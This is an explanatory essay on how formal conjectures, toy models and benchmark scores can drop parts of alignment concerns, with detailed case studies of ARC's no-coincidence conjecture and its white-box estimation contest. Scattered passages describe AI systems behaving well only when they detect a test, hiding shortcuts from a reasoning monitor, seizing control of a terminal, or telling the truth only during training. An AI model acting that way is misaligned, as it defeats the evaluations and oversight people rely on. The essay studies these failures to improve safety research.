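# Can language models tell when a formal or benchmark restatement has dropped part of an alignment concern?

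## What can go missing when an alignment concern is restated?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Most of its concerns were first stated in ordinary language. A model might behave well only when it detects a test, or it might learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards. Steady progress on concerns stated this way is hard because nobody can be certain when one has been resolved. Researchers therefore often replace them with something they can check: a mathematical conjecture, a simplified model of the situation, or a score on a benchmark (a standard test developers use to compare systems). But someone can prove the conjecture or raise the score without resolving the original concern.

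Language models now read research papers and write proofs well enough that researchers could ask them to catch such losses, but it is much less clear how well they would do it. Most of the measurements come from formalised mathematics and audits of benchmarks, where the original usually has a definite meaning. Alignment concerns are vaguer, and experts disagree about what they mean.

A restatement of an alignment concern can leave out how a machine acquires its preferences. As a natural first attempt, one alignment researcher defined the alignment problem as building the preferences of an arbitrary person into a machine smarter than that person. The researcher then pointed out that mind uploading would satisfy this definition. A computer running a scan of the person's brain would have the person's preferences, and it could be made smarter than the person by letting it all but pause the outside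 world whenever it wants time to think. But this doesn't help with current worries about AI, because brain scanning of that quality is at least decades behind AI, and the machines people worry about acquire their preferences by learning. Such a machine might become competent enough to interfere with its own training before it has learned what anyone wants. The researcher restored this concern by redefining the problem as building an intelligent machine that quickly learns to share a person's preferences without damaging those preferences in the process.

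The *concern* is the worry about machines that learn, as the people who hold it would put it in ordinary language. The first definition is a *restatement*, a more exact substitute that people can use to check their progress. It doesn't mention learning, which is an *omission*, a part of the concern that the restatement drops, weakens or replaces. Uploading is a *spurious solution* because it satisfies the restatement without addressing the concern. It is also a *separating example*, a case that passes under one version and fails under the other. A restatement is *faithful* when it means exactly what the concern means.

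Even this case is open to dispute. The researcher would be quite happy with an upload, if one were available, and counts anything better as a bonus. Someone who fears what a copied human might do with unlimited thinking time would reply that both definitions leave out something important. The author's intention usually settles such a dispute in a textbook exercise, but many people share an alignment concern, and they may not agree on what it includes.

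### Ways of losing content

Restatements in alignment are mostly conjectures, toy models or metrics. A conjecture is an exact mathematical claim that could be proved or refuted. For example, the no-coincidence conjecture takes the hope that striking behaviour in a neural network always has an explanation and restates it in terms of circuits. A toy model is an artificial setting small enough for researchers to work out everything that happens in it. One example is an assistance game, in which a machine must infer a person's goals while helping them. A metric is a number, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

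Developers train on metrics as well as reporting them, and *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a model learns from. The paper's central proposal restates alignment as a question of generalization, namely whether a learner that succeeds on the proxies it has seen also succeeds on unseen ones. This restatement is faithful only if what people truly want behaves like another unseen proxy.

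A restatement loses content most simply by dropping a condition. Suppose a designer wants a machine to obey its user, and defines the user as whoever controls a certain terminal. A machine that seizes the terminal becomes its own user, so it meets the requirement by obeying itself. The designer left out the condition that the control must be legitimate. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found the same kind of omission in mathematics when they audited five problem collections used to test theorem-proving models for *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. One problem covered both an inequality and the cases in which equality holds, but its formal version kept only the inequality.

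Telling whether a dropped condition does any harm takes judgement. Another of the audit's examples is a linear algebra exercise about a map on a finite-dimensional space, whose formal version leaves out "finite-dimensional". The result does not need this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues call it essential. The axiom of choice, which is among the standard axioms of the formal language they used, implies that every subspace has a complement, so the result also holds in infinite dimensions. The formal version departs from the textbook only by being more general, and it is still true.

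A restatement can also change a quantifier, the part of a sentence that fixes whether a claim covers every case or only some. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether it meets a non-trivial standard of alignment. This means that no single method of checking works for every AI system. The result is easily misread as the stronger claim that no AI system can be checked by any method. That claim is false, because the paper also describes a set of AIs that are provably aligned, having been built out of provably aligned operations. Most people's concern differs from both claims because it is about one particular system, the model that a company is about to release.

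A restatement can cover fewer cases than the original concern. Assistance games, for example, seem to work as intended when the person is perfectly rational or when the designer can specify every departure from rationality in advance, but the concern is about actual people, who fit neither description. A similar error occurs in formal mathematics when a translator writes natural numbers where the problem meant integers. Subtraction then stops at zero, so 2 − 3 comes out as 0.

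Restatements often replace the worst case with an average. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help on one query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of finding no such answer, and the average score will look excellent. Over 90,000 queries from real users, the same model will give about nine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For misuse, the better of two forecasting methods had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, against 2.37 for the other. Such forecasts give a rough estimate of the worst case, which the average score can't provide.

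A *vacuous statement* is true only because nothing can satisfy its conditions. "Every model that passes this audit is honest" is true, and worthless, if the audit is so strict that no model could pass it. In a benchmark of combinatorics problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a formal statement that nothing could satisfy, owing to a slip in how it encoded the word "smallest". Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could solve the problem without doing any combinatorics. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings across roughly 10,000 problems, and for 398 of these there was a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a proof of vacuity. (Many of the problems appear in several versions, so the figures are not error rates.)

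When a concern is restated as a metric, the score can also improve without the concern being addressed. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. Mentions will fall, but the score will be the same whether the model takes fewer shortcuts or has only stopped mentioning them. In a real case, thezvi's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon* reviewed Google's safety report on that model and found good results on everyday safety measures alongside a much higher awareness of being tested. It was unclear how much this awareness affected the results, and there was evidence in both directions.

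### What Lean checks

Several of these examples come from Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its core, the kernel, checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches what the author had in mind. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem's statement means. It then describes four increasingly strict checks, from tick marks in the editor to a tool called comparator, which guards against proofs designed to deceive. All four assume that the formal statement is the right one.

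That assumption is manageable for a theorem with a short statement. Miranda (2026) observes in *Asking the Right Question* that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is long and intricate but the statement is short, so people can leave the proof to the kernel and focus on the statement. Miranda adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. Restatements of alignment concerns are unlikely to be as short. A theorem about deceptive systems would need definitions of "deceptive", "system" and probably many other terms, and each definition can leave out part of the concern.

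Models now also do much of the translating into Lean, called *autoformalization*, which adds another way for the formal version to differ from the original. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a wrong proof. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show whether the user's original argument was valid.

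They found mismatches on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A lemma in the written paper bounds one function by another using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less. These mismatches don't threaten the main theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the accompanying paper.

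### What a critic has to do

A *critic* is a language model whose task is to find faults in a restatement rather than solve it. It receives the original concern and the restatement, and reports what the restatement has dropped. It can compare the two directly, turn the formal version back into ordinary language and compare that with the original (*back-translation*), or search for separating examples. If the restatement is a benchmark, the critic has to judge its *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures.

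Bastounis and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this role. They told the model they were concerned about the translation of the lemma just described and asked for any discrepancies. In under four minutes, it identified the extra derivative, gave the line numbers and traced the difference to a step in the Lean proof that the paper does not use. This is impressive reading but weak evidence about critics, because they had already told the model which lemma they suspected.

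A critic can overlook an omission (a *miss*) or reject a faithful restatement (a *false alarm*). The miss rate is the share of restatements with an omission in which the critic overlooks it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful restatements that the critic rejects. Measuring both rates matters because a critic that objected to everything would never miss an omission but would be useless. We can't estimate how often GPT-6 would have objected to a sound lemma from one suspicious lemma.

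Whether missed defects or false alarms are worse depends on who deals with the output. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote their audit prompts to miss few defects, and accepted that people would have to verify what the models flagged. That is sensible when the flags are easy to verify. The finite-dimension exercise has a provable answer, which someone with a textbook could find in an afternoon. But no proof can settle whether "quickly learns" belongs in the definition of alignment, and one expert may score an objection as a false alarm when another considers it the main point. Much of alignment research is in this sense a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

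Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This limit applies to all possible texts, so a critic could still do well on the texts people actually write.

### Why posing the question is becoming the bottleneck

When proofs were slow to produce, a badly chosen statement wasted some years of a few people's time, and they had many chances to notice the problem. That has changed quickly. OpenAI released its Navier-Stokes proof on 8 September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Anthropic's complete formalisation of Fermat's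 Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A commenter on that post thought bugs in Lean were an unlikely source of error, and that a wrongly coded problem statement was a more likely one.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes a new division of labour in which a model can prove a given formal statement and the user can concentrate on getting the formal objects right.

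Some alignment theorists argue that AI is improving faster at mathematics than at AI research, so there should be a period in which people can verify things about AI systems faster than the systems advance. The supply of statements worth proving would limit how much people could use that period. Sceptics answer that almost no well-defined mathematical problems currently exist whose solution would help much, and that reducing a concern to such a problem is most of the work of solving it. Others reply that easily produced proofs help with the reduction too, since a theorist can work out the consequences of a candidate definition in an afternoon and then discard it. That seems right, but the theorist still has to recognise which consequences are bad.

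Mathematicians have already encountered a version of this difficulty. The Navier-Stokes prize problem required a proof about the equations, but many of the people working on it wanted understanding. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that deeper insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for complicated fluid flows. The 166-page proof has not supplied that insight so far. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the text, though Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Terence Tao said more generally, in a lecture covered by The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, that solving problems is only a means to broader ends.

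In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) argued that the main bottleneck in alignment research is finding precise questions that capture the concern. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered explicitly lacked such questions. Africa thought a model could propose twenty formalisations for a researcher to sift, but could not yet replace the judgement of which one captures the concern. Africa expected AI to roughly double the pace of this work, with no step change within eighteen months. This forecast may be too cautious, because it dates from March 2026, before the year's largest mathematical results. However, those results are evidence that models can prove statements, and a model might be very good at that but still poor at choosing which statements to prove. Africa described the quantitative evidence on models' ability to formalise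 a concern as "thin" and asked readers to point out any good benchmarks.

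## How can a conjecture miss the idea behind it?

Researchers rarely publish the versions of a conjecture they reject, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, did so for its computational no-coincidence conjecture. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and released it in February 2025. Each rejected version lost a different part of the idea, and readers have since found gaps in the version ARC kept.

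### The idea

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians believe some statements that nobody has proved. For example, most expect every digit to appear equally often in π. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, and Gowers proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The reason can fall short of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives Chebyshev's bias as an example. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understood roughly why, but the only proof at the time assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

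ARC wants to explain neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random one would, which is a surprising mathematical fact about its weights, and ARC hopes to find the internal structure responsible. People would not need to understand the explanation, because an algorithm would use it to notice when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, or to estimate the risk of a very rare disaster. The plan only works if such explanations exist. Some researchers shared ARC's intuition that they do and others did not. The claim was hard to argue about because it was informal, so ARC wrote a formal version. The concern in this case is whether the behaviour of a trained network always has an explanation that an algorithm could use.

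### The statement

The conjecture is about reversible circuits. A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another, and it is reversible if no gate ever gives the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that receives C together with an extra string of bits (the advice). V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and it meets two conditions:

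- For every C with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

P represents the outrageous coincidence, and the advice represents the reason behind it. The 99% condition prevents V from accepting every circuit, but still lets it accept a few that look as if they might have P but don't.

An input ending in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. If C were a random permutation of all the 3n-bit strings, each of these inputs would have a chance of 2^−n of producing an output that ends in n zeros, and a chance of 1 − 2^−n of avoiding it. If the inputs were independent, the chance that all of them avoid it would be

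(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 3 this is (7/8)^64, or about 1 in 5,100, and for n = 4 it is (15/16)^256, or about 1 in 15 million. By n = 10 the chance is about 10^−445. These estimates treat the inputs as independent, which is not quite right because a permutation never repeats an output. An exact count gives 1 in 9,500 for n = 3 and 1 in 26 million for n = 4.

A small probability doesn't necessarily make a coincidence outrageous, since unlikely things happen when there are enough chances. A sceptic in the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that most true mathematical facts hold for no particular reason, like a simple program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that ten bits can pick out about 1,000 cases, so something expected to happen 1% of the time should happen in about ten of them without needing a reason.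 ARC chose the property P to be so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance. The sceptic still thought that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own unprovable truths, which would look like coincidences.

By Hilton's standard, P is not yet outrageous at n = 3 or n = 4. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, drawing each gate from the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. Even at n = 4, this allows vastly more than 26 million circuits, so many of them have P by chance. The probability that a random circuit has P, e^(−2^n), falls below one over the number of circuits only from about n = 16. From then on, any circuit with P should have it because of some structure. The simplest example is the circuit that flips every bit, which turns n final zeros into n final ones.

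Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, reported that small circuits with P had very obvious structure in ARC's experiments. These circuits had about n layers, so they scrambled their input less than circuits with n² layers would. Neyman added that the question remains open for large circuits, where ARC's belief rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle.

The calculation also treats a deep random circuit as a random permutation. Gowers conjectured that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this as still wide open, because a proof would imply that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). ARC's conjecture doesn't need a result that strong. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) cites a proof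 by Gay and colleagues that random reversible circuits have nearly independent outputs. If the outputs on any two inputs are close enough to independent, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of P to about 2^−n, which is under 1% from n = 7 onwards. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2^n), but it still makes P rare. Hilton thought ARC would have had to abandon the conjecture if P had turned out to be common.

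### What the earlier drafts left out

ARC began with graphs rather than circuits. In the setting Hilton described, a graph has three groups of n vertices, and each possible edge between two groups is present with a probability of about 1/√n. Such a graph has roughly n^1.5 triangles, and ARC counted anything somewhat above n^1.75 as a coincidence. With n = 10,000, a coincidence means more than 10 million triangles, when the normal count is within a few thousand of 1 million. The verifier had to run in linear time, because in polynomial time it could simply count the triangles.

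This version turned out to be true, and Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended it to polygons and to permanents, a matrix quantity that is very hard to compute. But the reason was dull, because every coincidence in this setting has one of a few standard explanations. The number of triangles is the trace of a product of three matrices, and it can be that large only if the edges are unevenly spread or one of the matrices has an unusually large singular value, which a single vector can demonstrate. Gowers's principle is about all of mathematics, where coincidences have many different kinds of explanation, and the draft didn't capture that variety.

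The first draft of the conjecture about circuits used ordinary circuits, with n bits of input and one bit of output, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier can satisfy this version by running the circuit on a few inputs and accepting if every output is 1. If random circuits behaved like random functions, seven fixed inputs would be enough, since a random function returns 1 on all seven with probability 1/128, which is within the 1% allowance. This solution is spurious because the verifier ignores the advice, so a proof of this version would have had nothing to do with explanations.

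Ordinary random circuits don't behave like random functions. According to ARC, some of the most natural ways of generating them give mostly circuits that always output 0 or always output 1, so a circuit that always outputs 1 isn't surprising. If more than 1% of random circuits always output 1, V can't accept all of those and still reject 99% of random circuits. So the draft was trivially true for one meaning of "random circuit" and trivially false for another.

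ARC next tried circuits with 2n bits of input and n bits of output, and asked that the circuit never output all zeros. This closes the sampling loophole, because a random function gives all zeros on about one input in 2^n. With n = 100, a verifier would need around 10^30 runs to find such an input. However, random circuits of this kind still tend to be constant, and a constant circuit avoids all zeros unless that is its constant output. Reversible circuits solved this problem because their gates never merge two different inputs, so the circuit can't be constant.

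### Gaps in the published version

One reader noticed that the repair depends on which gates the circuit uses. The Toffoli gate, which is ARC's own example of a reversible gate, flips its third bit when the other two are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore leaves an input of all zeros unchanged. Both the input and the output end in n zeros, so no such circuit has P, and a verifier that rejects everything meets both conditions. ARC's suggested recipe avoids this problem because it draws from all 40,320 gates. But ARC also wrote that the choice of random circuits probably doesn't matter much as long as they are deep enough to mix well. The Toffoli circuits are a separating example for that remark, which omits the condition that the gates can change the all-zeros string.

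Another gap is in the comparison ARC uses to recommend the conjecture to computer scientists. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that is easy to check, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has P is a coNP question, because a single bad input proves that it doesn't. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. ARC describes its conjecture as a much weaker form of that claim, and states that changing 99% to 100% would make the two equivalent. Taken literally, the 100% version contradicts itself, because V must accept every circuit with P and the recipe sometimes generates such circuits. A reader suggested adding "for which P(C) is false" to the 99% condition. ARC agreed that this was a bit more natural, and noted that the two wordings are equivalent as long as P is rare.

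ARC's proof that P is hard to decide also contains a slip. A footnote takes an ordinary circuit C and builds a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ leaves all three blocks alone when C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when C(x) = 0. Suppose z starts as all zeros. If some x makes C output 1, z stays all zeros for that x, so P(C′) is false. If no x does, C is unsatisfiable and z always ends as all ones, so P(C′) is true. P(C′) therefore holds exactly when C is unsatisfiable, but the footnote has "satisfiable". The construction is right and gives the coNP-hardness that ARC needs, whereas the sentence as printed would give NP-hardness. The slip doesn't affect the conjecture, but anyone who formalised the footnote word for word would be trying to prove something false.

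Readers also asked why ARC chose 99%. The choice was partly for convenience and partly because 99% of random objects look random, but not all do. For instance, almost every long random string has close to half zeros, but a few don't. To meet a 99% condition, V only has to spot some structure that might produce P, without deciding whether P holds.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a weakened form of the conjecture (the one restricted to circuits without P) implies the same statement with any percentage below 100. Each round of the argument removes some fraction of V's remaining wrong acceptances and makes V slower. Suppose each round removes a tenth of them and squares the bound on V's running time. Going from 99% to 99.9% then takes 22 rounds and multiplies the exponent in the bound by about 4 million. V still runs in polynomial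 time, but nobody could ever run it. Polynomial time is therefore a poor substitute here for usability, which is part of what ARC wants. The post's author was inclined to think the conjecture false.

### Carrying the conjecture over to neural networks

ARC's concern is about neural networks, which are very different from reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson tried to address this difference by studying neural networks with random weights. Using an approximation for wide networks, they showed that such a network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input) is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. Tanh meets both conditions, but the more common ReLU does so only if it is shifted down by 1/√(2π).

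They then stated a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. Each input is 1 or −1, and a network has P if no combination of inputs makes all n outputs negative. They were agnostic about whether this version is true, but proposed it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's conjecture.

P is too common in Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^−n, so a random network has one such output on average. If the outputs are independent, the chance of having none is (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), or about 1/e, so about 37% of random networks satisfy P. V would have to accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks, which is impossible, so the conjecture as printed is false whatever the truth about explanations. ARC's version has 2^(2n) inputs but only 2^n possible endings, and this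 surplus of inputs makes P outrageously unlikely. Dunbar and Aaronson's version uses the same form of property without the surplus. By the same count, requiring only the first half of the output entries to be negative would restore the surplus, since a random network would then have about 2^(n/2) such outputs.

The same number, 1/e, appears in one of ARC's footnotes as a rough estimate of the chance that a circuit has P if it leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. For ARC, this explains why V must sometimes accept circuits without P. Leaving the first n bits unchanged makes P fairly likely, so V has to accept that structure as a reason.

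A reader of ARC's post argued more generally that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, or is even equivalent to it. The reader sketched a version about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which P is the property of predicting some source of text with a low average error. The reader thought the sampling trick wouldn't work on this version, because a few inputs can't refute a claim about an average.

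But V can run the transformer on a fixed sample of text and accept if the error is low, without refuting anything. If the sample is large enough in proportion to the transformer's size, it gives a good estimate of the error for every transformer of that size at once, so V would accept all the good predictors and reject nearly all random transformers. V would need a way to generate the sample without true randomness, but ARC allows something similar in its objection to its own "always outputs 1" draft. The criticism was sound, and the sketch reopened the loophole that ARC had already closed.

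### What a proof would leave open

ARC acknowledged most of this. It called the conjecture its best attempt and expected to revise the formulation if someone found a clever way to trivialise it. Even if the conjecture is true, it might not mean what ARC wants, because the advice could make V accept without describing any structure in the circuit. ARC also said that a mistake in the statement might make the conjecture false, though it thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

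Dunbar and Aaronson read more into the outcome than ARC does. If the conjecture is true and has an accurate verifier, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make it feasible to interpret networks. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect AI models to contain some. ARC's caution seems better justified, because many versions of the conjecture have been true or false for reasons unrelated to structure.

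The conjecture may never be proved. If it is true, ARC expects it to be independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because it is probably impossible to rule out that some circuit has P by luck. Refuting it would also be hard, because, as *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out, a refutation would prove that NP and coNP are different. ARC formalised Gowers's principle so that people could at least ask whether it is true, but it may have produced a statement that nobody can settle. People could still make progress by proposing a particular V and trying to break it, and ARC thinks finding a plausible V is realistic.

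The conjecture also requires only that the advice exist, not that anyone could find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later acknowledged this problem in *Competing with sampling*, which replaces the conjecture with a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, an algorithm that has a good explanation of a network should be able to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as someone who spends the same time running it on random inputs. The first draft of this principle also had a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC asked for estimates across many randomly chosen situations. Since an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, ARC also added a version in which a second algorithm must build the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether this is possible,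 though a researcher who had returned to ARC replied there that the answers had become much clearer in 2026.

Some people doubt that explanations of this kind would help much even if ARC could find them. One commenter on the original post suggested that a network's low error comes mostly from the huge number of facts it has stored. ARC replied that an explanation would include such regularities, for example that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The commenter thought the hard parts of alignment were recognising catastrophic outputs and anticipating situations that no dataset contains. On that view, the conjecture could be true for the reasons ARC hopes and still fail to address the larger concern.

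When ARC published the conjecture, it had not worked on it directly for some time, and it now organises its research around the sampling principle. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. In notes titled *refuting NCP*, a researcher argues against some related formal versions, but a later edit marks those versions as ones that "don't count". Nobody appears to have used a language model to challenge or repair the conjecture either, although some of its faults, such as the 1/e count, can be found with a few lines of arithmetic.

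## How can a toy model and its score miss the concern?

The matching sampling principle from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a practical advantage over the no-coincidence conjecture because people can write and compare estimation programs. In 2026 ARC set up the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, to find better programs. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC ultimately wants to know whether a highly intelligent AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not settle this, because it might recognise a staged opportunity to misbehave (a "honey pot") and behave well. A white-box method also examines the system's weights, so it might reveal behaviour that no test provokes.

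The contest replaces this concern with a toy model (a small neural network with random weights) and a score for predicting the network's average output.

### The task and its score

A contestant's program receives the weights of a network and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The network's input X is a list of n random numbers from a standard bell curve. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

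h⁽⁰⁾ = X, h⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

The network is untrained, and its weights also come from a bell curve, with variance 2/n. In the first prize round, each network had 32 layers of 256 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

The average output of a first-layer neuron is easy to calculate. The neuron adds up bell-curve variables, so its total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to the length of its weight vector, ‖w‖. The average after ReLU is exactly ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.56 for a typical neuron. From the second layer onwards, the totals no longer follow an exact bell curve, and nobody has an exact formula for the average. ARC's own method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate summary of the distribution (means, variances and some higher-order statistics) from each layer to the next. The method breaks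 down as networks get deeper.

The simplest alternative is Monte Carlo sampling: running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. One run takes about 2 × 256² × 32 ≈ 4.2 million arithmetic operations, so the Phase 1 budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations allows about 65,000 runs. The organisers' sampling baseline had a mean squared error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of about 0.0008.

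A program's score on each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the number of operations it uses, B is the budget, and lower is better. (An early version of AIcrowd's rules had 0.5 in place of 0.1.) A plain sampler gains nothing by using fewer runs, because halving the runs doubles the squared error and halves C/B. To beat the baseline, contestants had to get more accuracy out of each operation.

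The organisers also needed correct answers to mark against. They got these by sampling too, with about 15,000 times the contestants' budget, or roughly a billion runs per network. The contest could therefore include only questions that enough sampling can answer, whereas ARC's concern is about questions that sampling can't answer. The score can't show whether a method that works on the first kind would also work on the second.

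### What the task leaves out

A random network has learned nothing and has no goals, so it can't undermine anyone's control. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it starts there because white-box estimation is hard even for tiny trained networks. It is betting that people can first find good methods for random networks and then adapt them at each step of training. In a discussion of the contest, an ARC researcher argued that trained networks still contain all the mess of random ones, plus richer structure, and that attempts to interpret them often get stuck on the mess. This is a good reason to think the first step is necessary. The next step is to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

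ARC also had a practical reason to keep trained networks out of the contest. Contestants could have fitted a predictor to many trained networks in advance, and anyone who analysed the weights instead would have found it hard to compete.

The contest scores estimates of averages, which can miss the concern about rare events. In ARC's full plan, the estimator would predict the probability of a catastrophe. That probability is also an average (of a quantity that is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise), but squared error is a poor way to score estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million. A program that always answers "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻¹². Sampling with 65,000 runs has an expected squared error of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about 15 times worse, even though the program never examines the system. ARC has worked on rare outputs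 more directly, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk on that work, reports that white-box methods beat naive sampling. ARC then moved on to simpler models with random weights.

Real inputs don't come from a bell curve either. The inputs ARC cares about are more like the requests people will send to a future chatbot, which researchers know only through examples. ARC is willing to learn about inputs from samples, arguing that training may have shaped a model's weights to fool people but nothing has shaped the world's inputs that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for unusual situations, which the samples may not include. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

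The contest scores accuracy, but ARC wants understanding. It calls the methods it wants "mechanistic" and admits that it has no clear definition of the word. It usually explains that a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this by considering how many of the first billion or so whole numbers have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic method could start from 50%, for theoretical reasons, and treat each number as uninformative about the others, so the 20 cases above the expected 500 would raise its estimate by only 20 in a billion.

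Such a method relies on its starting assumptions for everything it hasn't examined, so someone has to point out any hidden structure in a trained network. A random network has no hidden structure, so the contest doesn't test the part of ARC's plan that would have to catch a deceptive system.

The rules allowed any method, including sampling, because ARC ultimately wants whichever works best. But ARC strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. If that is correct, people who pursue a better score will end up with mechanistic methods, and the score is a fair substitute for what ARC wants. Otherwise, they may end up with other methods.

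In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. For example, suppose a model told the truth only when it believed it was in training. Someone who knew why its answers were accurate in training could predict that they would stop being accurate once the model no longer believed this.

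### What contestants built

ARC encouraged contestants to use language models as much as they liked, partly to find out how far models could get by improving a well-defined score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) similarly has models improve scores on safety benchmarks. ARC wasn't sure that anyone would learn general lessons from entries written mostly by models.

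The warm-up round used networks with eight layers, and the best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's own cumulant method, corrected by small learned networks. ARC then made the networks four times deeper, expecting this to favour methods with a more thorough mechanistic analysis, but the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

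One high-scoring entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 points. The contest's networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation, and the problem reduces to averaging over the directions on a sphere in 256 dimensions. The points are spread so evenly that any polynomial of degree five or less has the same average over them as over the whole sphere. The program runs every network on these same points, whatever its weights, and averages the results.

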